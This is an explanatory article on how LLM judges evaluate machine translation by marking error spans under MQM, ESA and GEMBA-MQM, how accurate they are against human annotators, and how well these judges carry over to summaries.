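# Do LLM judges built for machine translation work for summaries, dialogue and other generated text?

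## How translation is evaluated by marking errors, and how LLM judges imitate it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate text that another system wrote. Machine translation has some of the most developed judges, and many of them work by error annotation. The judge marks each stretch of the translation that contains an error and labels the error's type and severity, and a short formula turns the marks into a score. This procedure imitates the one professional translators follow when they evaluate translations by hand. In principle, it could also be applied to summaries, reports generated from tables of figures, chatbot replies and stories, since these can contain errors too. Whether it works for them depends on what it relies on in translation.

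### From word overlap to marked errors

A sentence has too many correct translations to list in advance, so early automatic metrics compared the output with a human translation, called a reference, and counted the words or word sequences they shared. BLEU, from 2002, is the best known of these metrics. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues wrote in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) that such metrics became less reliable as translations improved and came to correlate little with human judgment.

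Human evaluation also had problems. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups submit systems for comparison, changed its protocol several times. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters scored adequacy and fluency in 2006, ranked competing outputs from 2008, and from 2017 used direct assessment, giving each segment (a sentence or sometimes a paragraph) a number from 0 to 100. None of these methods records where a translation went wrong. To save money, WMT also relied on researchers and crowd workers as raters. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the studies in favour of crowd workers had tested older systems, and that raters who see sentences in isolation cannot detect errors that only the surrounding text reveals.

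Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in ten outputs per language direction from WMT 2020, including human translations. The translators could see the whole document, and three of them annotated each segment, with 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. The resulting rankings differed greatly from WMT's. One human translation into German, a deliberately free paraphrase, had come last of the ten in the WMT ratings but ranked third by the professionals' error marks, ahead of every machine translation. For Chinese–English, the WMT ranking correlated negatively with the new one, and many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own raters did.

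But the raters became experts at the same time as the task became error marking. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals give each segment a single rating from 0 to 6, and those ratings put the systems in mostly the same order as the error marks. So a good part of the gain came from expertise. Error marking added finer distinctions between systems of similar quality and required raters to justify low scores by pointing to specific errors. Freitag and colleagues argue that raters implicitly identify errors whenever they give a rating, and that writing the errors down lets others derive different scores from the same marks. The first claim is plausible for translation, where the source text fixes what the output should say, but less obvious for a story.

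### MQM and ESA

MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, came out of EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. It is a general catalogue of translation problems from which each user picks the relevant ones. Freitag and colleagues built the version that most later work follows. An annotator reads a document in order and does three things for each segment:

1. Highlight every error span, the exact words that contain the error. The limit is five per segment; if there are more, the annotator keeps the five most severe.
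2. Choose a category from the error taxonomy, the fixed list of error types. The main headings are accuracy (mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation, register), terminology, style, and locale conventions such as date formats.
3. Choose a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or sits in a prominent place. A minor error is one that readers would notice without being misled. "Neutral" is for matters of taste.

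Annotators mark errors but do not assign scores. A segment's score is the weighted sum of its marked errors, averaged over annotators. A major error has a weight of 5, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a neutral error 0. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, the annotator gives it a single "non-translation" mark with a weight of 25. Segment scores therefore range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), though many later papers report them as negative numbers.

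The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues used 5. They tried values from 1 to 10, resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was under each, and chose 5 as the best balance between stability and the ability to tell systems apart. They also dropped the standard's "critical" grade, because the line between critical and major depends heavily on what the text is for. Both choices suited the ranking of good translation systems specifically.

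In an invented example, the German source is *Die Apotheke schließt heute um sechs, nicht um acht* ("The pharmacy closes at six today, not at eight"), and the machine output is "The pharmacy opens today on six, not at eigth." One annotator marks "opens" as a major mistranslation, "on" as a minor grammar error and "eigth" as a minor spelling error, for a score of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A second annotator overlooks "on", for a score of 6, and a third marks only "opens", for a score of 5. The segment's final score is the mean of the three, which is 6.

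MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as direct assessment, and they proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper compromise. An ESA annotator marks error spans as major or minor, without assigning error categories, and uses a special tag for missing content. The annotator then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view.

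That last step replaces the weighted sum, which Kocmi and colleagues wanted to drop because it grows with text length and can count one mistake several times. A text with two major errors scores −10, and the same text pasted twice scores −20, although its quality has not changed. In one of their examples of repeated marking, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for typing something in. The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake and gave the sentence a score of 70.

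The researchers tested ESA on twelve systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 English–German data. Annotators typically needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and both protocols ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM annotation. Agreement fell when the researchers computed MQM-style sums from the ESA marks instead of using the annotators' overall scores. The marks evidently left out some of what the annotators knew about the translations. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as WMT's current de facto gold standards.

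### Three prompts from 2023

The first LLM judges for translation gave holistic ratings, one number for the whole text. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann of Microsoft prompted GPT models for such ratings without worked examples and reported the best results yet on WMT's 2022 data. They said that worked examples and MQM-style prompts would likely improve the method.

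Fernandes and colleagues found that the models they tested used only a handful of the hundred available values when asked for a score, such as 0, 50, 90 and 95. Adding a demonstration (a worked example inside the prompt) did not help. When the demonstration carried the score 79, which the model had never produced, 79 began to dominate its output. Asking the model to list errors instead avoids this problem because the model never has to pick a number. In 2023, three research teams built judges on that idea. The judges differ mainly in where their demonstrations come from and in who or what counts the errors.

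**Error Analysis Prompting.** Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, split the job into two queries. In the first, the model sees one demonstration, a different one for each language pair, and lists the major and minor errors in the new translation. In the second it counts them. Ordinary code then computes

score = −w × (number of major errors) − (number of minor errors),

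where the researchers chose w separately for each model, taking the value that gave the best average results. Accuracy dropped when w fell below 3 and hardly moved once it reached 5, which suggests that the models were separating serious errors from slight ones in a meaningful way. The split mattered a lot for weaker models. With a single combined query, Meta's Llama 2 ordered 56.9% of system pairs correctly; with two queries it reached 85.4%. The model's counting turned out to be dispensable, because a simple pattern-matching script that counted the listed items did almost as well.

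**AutoMQM**, from Fernandes and colleagues, uses a single query. The prompt defines major and minor errors in two sentences and leaves a slot for the model to list error spans, each with a severity and a category. Code then applies the weights of Freitag and colleagues to that list. Without examples in the prompt, the output was uninformative or hard to parse, so they added examples from earlier WMT annotations by professionals. They rejected any set of examples with fewer than three errors, only one type of error, or a lopsided mix of major and minor errors. Results improved with up to four examples and then levelled off. Because the method needs annotated examples, the experiments covered only two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English.

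**GEMBA-MQM.** Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, removed that restriction by fixing the demonstrations once and for all. The prompt runs as follows:

1. An opening line gives the model the role of an annotator of machine translation quality.
2. Three demonstrations follow, one English–German, one English–Czech and one Chinese–English, whatever the languages of the text to be judged. In the Czech one the translation repeats the words for "in Vienna", and the model answer lists the repetition as a major error of the type accuracy/addition.
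3. Next come the new source text and its translation, with no reference. The judge is reference-free.
4. The instructions list the MQM categories and three severities. Critical errors inhibit comprehension, major ones disrupt the flow but leave the meaning understandable, and minor ones do neither.
5. The model returns its errors under the headings critical, major and minor, each with a category and the offending words.

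The score is again a weighted sum calculated outside the model, with weights of 25 for critical errors, 5 for major and 1 for minor. GEMBA-MQM includes the critical grade, which Freitag and colleagues had left out as too dependent on context. It also defines major errors differently. Freitag and colleagues define a major error as one that may mislead readers, whereas the GEMBA-MQM prompt defines it as one that still leaves the text understandable.

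Kocmi and Federmann also found that the list of error categories affects which errors a model marks. An early version of their prompt included locale conventions, and the model put 32% of the errors it marked in that category. In one case it flagged "16.50 Euros", a correct translation, apparently because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. After they deleted the category, the model marked about half of those errors under other categories and no longer marked the rest. In WMT's 2023 blind test, GEMBA-MQM ranked systems more accurately than any other entry. Kocmi and Federmann still advised academics to use it with caution, since OpenAI's GPT-4 might have seen published test data in training and could change or disappear at any time.

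These results come from models that have long been superseded, and recent evaluators perform much better. *Beyond Prompts* reports one that matches experts at finding error spans for about a twentieth of the cost. The prompts have stayed in use longer than the models, and *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reuses the GEMBA-MQM prompt with a machine-readable output format and a short explanation for each error.

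### A trained metric and a holistic judge

A model can learn to mark error spans from human annotations instead of being prompted to do so. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) trains a multilingual language model that reads text but does not generate it. The model scores the sentence's quality and tags each word fragment of the translation as fine, minor, major or critical, without assigning error categories. Neighbouring error tags merge into a span, which takes the worst severity inside it.

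xCOMET turns its spans into a number much as MQM does, with weights of 1, 5 and 10, and rescales the total e to (25 − e)/25, or to zero if e is 25 or more. The pharmacy sentence, with one major and two minor errors, gets (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72. This figure makes up only two ninths of the final score. The rest comes from the direct quality predictions, whose derivation no user can inspect. To train the metric, Guerreiro and colleagues used about a million direct assessments and 176,000 samples with MQM annotations, and took all the human annotations from public sources. They made up some further critical errors themselves, because real ones are rare in the data.

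By contrast, G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which was built for summaries and dialogue, marks no errors. The prompt describes the task and one aspect of quality, such as coherence. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps from this description, then rates the text from 1 to 5 with those steps in the prompt. Because models tend to give the same whole number repeatedly, Liu and colleagues average over the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If a model puts probability 0.1 on a 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 4, the score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. G-Eval is easy to move to a new task because it needs no error taxonomy, severities or weights, but a score of 3.2 for coherence doesn't show which sentences caused the problem.

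The table gives the score under each method if everyone finds the same three errors in the pharmacy sentence.

| Method | What the annotator or model produces | Where the score comes from | Pharmacy sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | Spans, categories, severities | Weighted sum | 7 |
| ESA | Spans, severities, a number from 0 to 100 | The annotator's number | No fixed value |
| Error Analysis Prompting | List of major and minor errors, then two counts | Weighted sum, major weight chosen per model | −7 if the major weight is 5 |
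| AutoMQM | Spans, categories, severities | MQM weights | −7 |
| GEMBA-MQM | Errors under three severities, with categories | Weights 25, 5, 1 | −7, or −27 if "opens" counts as critical |
| xCOMET | Severity tags and a direct quality score | Mixture of both | 0.72 for the span part |
| G-Eval | A rating from 1 to 5 for each aspect | Probability-weighted average | No fixed value |

In the GEMBA-MQM row, translating "closes" as "opens" is probably a major error by the wording of the prompt, because the sentence about the pharmacy is still comprehensible. If a model calls the error critical because a customer will find the door locked, the penalty nearly quadruples.

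### How researchers test a judge

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation method, usually by comparing its output with human judgments. This literature often uses three measures, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

**System-level accuracy** is the share of system pairs that the judge and the humans rank in the same order, based on each system's average segment score. For example, if human annotators give systems A, B and C average penalties of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, and a judge gives them 3.0, 4.2 and 4.0, the judge also ranks A above B and C but reverses B and C. Its accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The judge's penalties are far too high, but this doesn't affect its accuracy because only the order counts.

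**Segment-level correlation** compares judge and human scores for individual texts. If humans give four translations penalties of 0, 1, 6 and 7, and a judge gives them 0, 5, 1 and 10, the judge orders five of the six pairs correctly and one wrongly. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs: (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a completely reversed order. Pearson's correlation, also common, takes into account how far apart the scores are. Ties are frequent because many translations contain no errors and share the best score, so newer studies often report a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. Random scores would reach 33% on this measure.

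System-level accuracy is an easier test than segment-level correlation, because averaging over a thousand segments cancels out much of the random error. When Fernandes and colleagues prompted the larger version of Google's PaLM 2 for a single score, it ordered 90.1% of system pairs correctly, against 85.0% for the best trained metric. On individual English–German segments, though, its Pearson correlation was only 0.401, against 0.549 for the trained metric. Switching to AutoMQM raised PaLM 2's correlation to 0.432 for English–German, and from 0.349 to 0.442 for Chinese–English. The segment-level figure is the relevant one for readers who want to know whether a particular summary is sound.

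**Span F1** measures how closely the words a judge marks match those a human marked. In the pharmacy sentence, the human annotator marked "opens", "on" and "eigth". Suppose a judge marks "opens today on six". Two of its four words match the human's, so its precision is 0.5. It found two of the human's three words, so its recall is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.57.

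Researchers apply this measure differently, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Some count characters and others count words, some give partial credit when the severity is wrong, and some accept any overlap. Guerreiro and colleagues counted characters and measured 0.280 for their larger xCOMET model and 0.262 for GPT-4 with an AutoMQM-style prompt. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports between 0.39 and 0.44 for four newer models on other data.

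Agreement between human annotators is also low. In the same 2026 study, two rounds of human annotation reached at most 0.51 against each other. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their own work after two months, and the second set of marks overlapped with the first in only 29.3% of cases. Their annotators also marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's had marked 3.37 in the same translations. This is partly because annotators can disagree about both whether an error exists and where it begins and ends, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. That study adds a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-annotator agreement that corrects for chance, for spans without preset boundaries. Low agreement between people limits what we can learn about a judge by comparing it with any one of them.

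### The supply of human labels

Two of the teams that built these judges thought their methods might work beyond translation, but they ran experiments only on translation. Lu and colleagues wrote that their method could extend to other kinds of language generation, such as summarisation and data-to-text (writing reports from structured data). Fernandes and colleagues thought that similar prompts might suit other evaluation problems that had a fine-grained evaluation scheme. Kocmi and Federmann were more cautious and made no claim about whether GEMBA-MQM works even for languages with little training data.

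The proviso about a fine-grained scheme matters because translation had both such a scheme and many annotations that followed it. Freitag and colleagues released annotations for more than 100,000 segments in 2021, and further WMT campaigns added to them. For 2024 alone, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a public collection of nearly 50,000 system outputs with ESA annotations by professional translators. The benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for G-Eval had nothing similar for summaries or dialogue. The main ones, SummEval for summaries and Topical-Chat for dialogue, contain human ratings of four aspects of each text, such as fluency or engagingness, but don't show which words lowered a rating.

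The translation judges relied on human annotators' labels at every stage. xCOMET was trained on them, AutoMQM took its demonstrations from them, and Lu and colleagues needed them to choose the weight of a major error. GEMBA-MQM needs the least, only three demonstrations that take little time or expertise to write. But Kocmi and Federmann could only confirm that three were enough by comparing the results with human judgments, mainly the professional annotations in WMT's test sets.

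## How accurate these judges are on translation itself

Two studies from October 2026 disagree about how well LLM judges mark errors in translations. In one, the best judges did as well as expert linguists. In the other, people agreed with each other about error spans far more than models agreed with people. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how the researchers collected and compared the marks. Any test of these judges on summaries or stories needs their accuracy on translation as a baseline.

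### An expert-level result for English–Russian

*Beyond Prompts*, by researchers at Yandex and HSE University, tests judges on 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers took 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 data, preferring difficult ones on which systems disagreed, and paired each with two translations. Three professional linguists independently annotated every translation under RATE, a scheme related to MQM that has five severity grades. Grades 2 and 3 correspond to minor errors in MQM, and 4 and 5 to major ones. The linguists typically spent 14 minutes on a translation, while WMT's English–Russian annotators spent about 68 seconds in 2025.

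The researchers compared every judge with two of the three expert annotations and averaged the results. They scored the third expert's annotation the same way to see how well a competent human would do. A mark counted as correct if it shared at least one character with an expert's mark, and each mark could be matched only once.

| Annotator or judge | Precision | Recall | Span F1 | Ranking accuracy |
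|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessors without translation training | 47.1 | 39.3 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| WMT's own annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM prompt | 43.0 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| ORBIT, one call | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| ORBIT, three models fused | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The researchers call the judges they developed ORBIT. Ranking accuracy is the percentage of the 300 pairs in which the translation with the higher score derived from the marks also has the higher score from the experts.

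GEMBA-MQM and the one-call version of ORBIT both ran on GPT-5.4, so the 17-point difference in F1 comes entirely from the prompt. Their precision was similar, but ORBIT found twice as many of the errors that experts marked. It also found 74.7% of the major errors, while the third expert found 65.3%.

A judge with a higher F1 is not necessarily better at ranking. The fused judge had a higher F1 than the third expert but agreed with the experts' preference in about 18 fewer pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used alone with the one-call prompt, reached 74.7% on ranking with an F1 of only 47.9. The best judge for choosing between two systems might therefore not be the best one for correcting a text.

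The researchers estimate that judging 10,000 translations would cost $48,920 for one pass by an expert, $1,720 for the fused judge and $85 for a single call to GPT-5.4. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the prompt and the fusion method by comparing results on these same 600 translations.

### Which parts of the prompt mattered

The researchers first varied the instructions, using the slightly older GPT-5.2. GEMBA-MQM, with its original demonstrations, scored an F1 of 27.0. A long prompt that defined every RATE category and included short examples of errors scored 39.3. Without the examples, it scored 31.2, which was worse than a very brief task description (34.2). In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that describing more MQM subtypes to a model made it find more errors but also raise more false alarms. They got better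 results by training small classifiers to choose which categories, and how many subtypes, to show for each translation.

*Beyond Prompts* next tested full demonstrations from three sources. With WMT annotations, which experts had converted to RATE's categories and grades, the judge's average F1 fell from 39.3 with no demonstrations to 37.0, and all three runs scored below the starting point. Annotations by a single expert made little difference. Only the third source consistently helped. It consisted of eight passages, each in 12 translations, which linguists had annotated together, discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus.

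The harm probably arises because WMT's annotators mark so few errors. In the table above, they found only 12.3% of the errors that experts marked, and a judge that imitates them will also miss errors.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered far more than their number. Going from one demonstration to eight barely changed the average result, although it made the results steadier. Adding two demonstrations that the researchers picked to cover most error categories and severities raised the long prompt's F1 from 39.3 to 44.8. The long definitions were then no longer needed, since the brief prompt scored slightly higher with the same two demonstrations, at 45.7. But good demonstrations did not make up for weak instructions. GEMBA-MQM's instructions reached only 34.7 with the same two demonstrations.

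The choice among the leading models made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored 48.5 with the one-call prompt, almost the same as GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 24.6, mainly because it marked about 12 errors per translation, while an expert marked about five.

For the fused version, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each list errors, and Claude merges the lists. Fusing three runs of a single model gave an F1 of 50.8, so using different models added just over a point. When GPT-5.4 merged the lists instead, the F1 was 48.0, no better than a single call.

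### Five more language pairs

The researchers then ran the same configurations, with the English–Russian demonstrations, on five other language pairs that WMT annotators had marked under MQM or ESA. This test is fairer than the first because they had fixed the design beforehand. For a human baseline, they compared a second annotator with the first annotator.

| Language pair and protocol | F1, second human | F1, GEMBA-MQM | F1, ORBIT one call | F1, ORBIT fused | Precision, human | Precision, ORBIT one call |
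|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 35.7 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 37.1 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2 | 19.3 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 36.0 | 22.1 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 11.6 |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 18.1 | 10.7 |

ORBIT beat the second human annotator on both MQM language pairs, but its precision fell sharply on the ESA pairs. For English–Italian, the fused judge found 70.1% of the errors the first annotator had marked, compared with 25.5% for the second human, but only 10.5% of the judge's marks matched any of those errors.

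The ESA annotations are much sparser. Figures in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) show that annotators marked no errors in 55% to 69% of the translations in these three ESA sets, against 19% to 27% in the two MQM sets. If a translation contains ten errors and a hurried annotator marks only two, a judge that finds eight of the ten, including those two, has a precision of 25%, even though all its marks are right. Perrella and colleagues observed the same pattern among the systems entered in WMT's 2025 evaluation task. Average precision was 21.6 on MQM data and 10.2 on ESA data, while recall was slightly higher on ESA.

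But low precision could also mean that judges invent errors, and there is some evidence for both explanations. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment where human annotators marked 1.59. In the samples they read, most of the extra marks were not hallucinations. For example, GPT-4o fairly objected to "The battery is working" as a translation of a Chinese sentence meaning that the battery is in use. Still, many of the extra marks did not improve the correlation with human scores. When Wang and colleagues had the model grade severity from 1 to 5 and discarded grades 1 and 2, nearly half of the marks disappeared and the correlation rose slightly, from 0.492 to 0.504.

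In a separate experiment for *Beyond Prompts*, experts annotated 600 further translations, then revised their annotations after reading the fused judge's reports. They marked 5.60 errors per translation before reading the reports and 7.04 after, while the reports listed 8.09. So the experts accepted some of the additional errors the judge had found, though people may also defer to suggestions they wouldn't have made themselves.

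### Results that favour the humans

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by researchers at Apple, found by contrast that models matched human annotations less closely than human annotations matched each other. The researchers gave four models a version of the human annotators' guidelines, without example annotations. On WMT's 2025 ESA data, which covers 14 language pairs, two rounds of human annotation had a span F1 of 0.45 against each other, while the models scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the humans. On Apple's own MQM annotations of web texts in 70 language pairs, the figures were 0.36 for humans and 0.23 to 0.33 for models.

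The models did worst on minor errors and rare categories. For major errors in the web texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.24 against 0.20).

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) also reports that automatic judges still fell well short of humans at detecting errors, marking their exact spans and grading their severity. The Apple researchers put the best entries' span F1 at 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for humans. In a separate score-prediction task, LLM judges were the best at ranking whole translation systems, but on individual segments they did worse than three older metrics that compare the output with a human translation. One of these, chrF, only counts shared character sequences. Lavie and colleagues call the segment result surprising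 and cannot fully explain it. The passages were deliberately hard, and the task included languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri.

### How the counting changes the answer

The two studies report different levels of agreement between humans. On the 2025 ESA data, the Apple researchers measured 0.45 between humans, but the second human in *Beyond Prompts* scored only 0.17 to 0.27 on three language pairs from the same collection. On WMT's 2023 MQM data, the Apple researchers measured 0.51, while *Beyond Prompts* reports 0.36 and 0.43. Both studies count two marks as a match if they overlap by a single character, but *Beyond Prompts* lets each mark match only once. The Apple paper mentions no such limit, so one long mark could count as finding several errors.

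The Apple average also includes Egyptian Arabic, where about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines tell annotators to mark such translations in full, so their spans easily coincide. Perrella and colleagues also warn that the two annotations of a translation in the 2025 ESA data are not guaranteed to come from different people. This could raise agreement in both studies, because someone who annotates the same text twice will probably agree with themselves more than with another person.

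The matching rule changes the result for judges too. In the earlier pharmacy example, the human marked "opens", "on" and "eigth", and the judge marked "opens today on six" as a single error. Four common rules give four different scores:

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap, each mark matched once (*Beyond Prompts*) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
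| Partial credit for overlap, each mark matched once | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Share of characters in common (close to WMT's 2025 rule) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

In the third row, the judge's mark is 18 characters long and only the five in "opens" count, so precision is 5/18. The judge recovers one of the three human marks completely, so recall is 1/3.

Perrella and colleagues tested such rules by deliberately making the judges' marks worse. When they padded every mark with extra characters on both sides, scores under the any-overlap rule went up, because longer marks overlap more of the human's marks. Deleting marks at random also raised scores when they calculated F1 for each translation and then averaged, because a judge that marks nothing gets full credit on any translation where the human marked nothing.

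They recommend partial credit, averaged over all the marks in the test set together. The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the rankings. One 2025 entry by Yeom, Ryu and colleagues, who also wrote *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs* (2025), ranked first of 13 judges under exact match and twelfth under WMT's rule.

ORBIT's result is weaker under partial-credit scoring. In the sensitivity analysis in *Beyond Prompts*, this scoring lowers the third expert's F1 from 45.5 to about 40. The one-call judge's F1 falls to 39.6 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.8 on Claude Opus 4.6 and about 35 on GPT-5.4, so none of the three models matches the expert any more. Nearly all of the loss is in precision, which means the models find the right place but mark too much text around it.

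The researchers defend their looser rule by saying they wanted to know whether a judge identifies the error, which is reasonable for many uses. They also had GPT-5.4 decide which marks described the same error, although it was one of the models being scored. On that basis, the expert scored 53.1, the single calls 51.7 to 54.1 and the fused judge 56.4.

Perrella and colleagues made the most careful comparison of humans and models, using only test sets in which three people had annotated each translation. Under partial credit, the two human baselines for WMT's 2022 English–German data scored 43.6 and 41.3, and the best model scored 31.1. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the humans scored 39.8 and 42.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0. People usually scored higher than the models, but the margin depended heavily on the data.

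The choice of model explains some of the remaining difference. *Beyond Prompts* tested a plain prompt on the 2023 data, adapted from the ESA guidelines and without demonstrations. With GPT-5.4, this prompt scored 36.4 for English–German and 42.9 for Chinese–English, which is level with the second human. Apple's four models were mostly older or smaller, and three of them ran with reasoning switched off or set low.

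The evidence suggests that the strongest judges locate errors about as well as a trained annotator, but mark where each error starts and ends less precisely. Matching a trained annotator is a modest standard, since even experts who spend 14 minutes on a translation reach an F1 of only 45.5 with each other. Cheaper models with generic prompts still do worse.

### What carries over between languages and protocols

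Demonstrations transfer surprisingly well between languages. *Beyond Prompts* replaced its English–Russian demonstrations with ones in the language pair under test. F1 barely changed for English–German (39.1 against 39.2) and fell slightly for Chinese–English (48.4 against 50.0). The demonstrations seem to teach a model what counts as an error and how thoroughly to mark errors, neither of which depends much on the language.

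ORBIT's thoroughness helps less on ESA data than on MQM data. On all three ESA language pairs, the plain prompt adapted from the ESA guidelines beat both versions of ORBIT, with F1 scores of 32.1, 22.7 and 21.7. ORBIT won on both MQM pairs. The same judge can therefore score well or poorly depending on how much the human annotators chose to mark.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* also covers some smaller languages. One professional in each of nine European languages, including Estonian, Lithuanian and Slovene, annotated 25 translated test questions. GPT-5.2 reached an average span F1 of 0.55, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78 by language, while three other LLMs scored 0.13 to 0.23. With 25 items per language and no second annotator, the study can't show whether 0.55 is close to human agreement. Its matching rule also favours long marks, because the overlap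 only has to cover 80% of the shorter mark.

LLM judges can fail badly on a requirement that people find obvious. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the models were told to give zero to any text in the wrong variety of the language. When translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, human annotators gave them zero and agreed almost perfectly, but the models gave them high scores because the meaning was right.

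## Moving a translation judge to summaries unchanged

Researchers can reuse all or part of a translation judge for summaries in four ways. They can reuse the prompt, for example by giving a model the GEMBA-MQM text with a summary in place of the translation. They can reuse a trained metric such as xCOMET, which was trained to detect errors using annotated translations. They can keep only the method of marking spans with categories and severities, and write a new list of errors for summaries. Or they can keep only the scoring rule, under which a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, however the judge finds the errors.

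In an invented example, a news article reports that a city's pharmacies will close at six instead of eight from Monday because they are short of staff. The summary reads "The city's pharmacies will close at eight from Monday." A model given the translation prompt may flag "eight" as an error, but it may also list the staff shortage as an omission, which it would be in a translation. xCOMET returns a score that it learned to predict from pairs of texts with the same content. A new error taxonomy could include "contradicts the article" and allow harmless omissions. With either taxonomy, the scoring rule deducts 5 points for "eight" if the judge calls it a major error.

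A failure in one of these is weak evidence about the others, because they can fail for different reasons. If the prompt fails, its list of translation errors may be the cause, and a better list could fix it. If xCOMET fails, the most likely cause is its training data, which a prompted model doesn't depend on. Even when the errors are marked perfectly, the score can be poor if the weights don't match how much each error bothers readers of a summary.

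### A large test of prompts

The most direct test is *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Eger, 2024). They ran 720 scoring prompts on seven open models, for both translations and summaries. Each prompt combines one of 24 ways of asking for a judgment, one of 10 output formats and one of three base prompts. The base prompts tell the model to answer at once, to reason first, or to describe its emotions and then reason. All the prompts are reference-free, and none asks for a list of errors. Only the words that name the task differ between the translation and summary versions.

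Leiter and Eger tested all 720 prompts on one dataset, then nine of the best on further test sets. They also ran the GEMBA-MQM prompt on Platypus2-70B, which is based on Meta's Llama 2 and was the strongest model in their experiment. For comparison, they included xCOMET and a fixed prompt from *Which is better?* (2023) that lists criteria and steps for evaluating a summary and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. That prompt had won the summary part of Eval4NLP, a 2023 contest for prompting open models to act as judges.

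The table gives Kendall correlations with human scores for individual texts. All the prompts in it ran on Platypus2-70B.

| Test data | GEMBA-MQM prompt | Fixed summary prompt | Best scoring prompt | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight translation sets (range) | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| SummEval, 320 news summaries | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Eval4NLP test set, 671 Wikipedia summaries | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
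| Seahorse, 18,330 multilingual summaries | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

GEMBA-MQM was competitive on translation but nearly useless on summaries. The "best scoring prompt" column somewhat overstates how well the simple prompts did, because it shows the best of many attempts, while GEMBA-MQM had only one. The fixed summary prompt didn't have this advantage and still beat GEMBA-MQM by a wide margin on all three summary sets.

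Reuse in the opposite direction worked better. Leiter and Eger ran the fixed summary prompt on translations, apparently without changing its description of the input. It beat GEMBA-MQM on three of the eight translation sets, the three with translations into English. A prompt that asks for a rating seems to contain little that is specific to one task.

### What the failure leaves open

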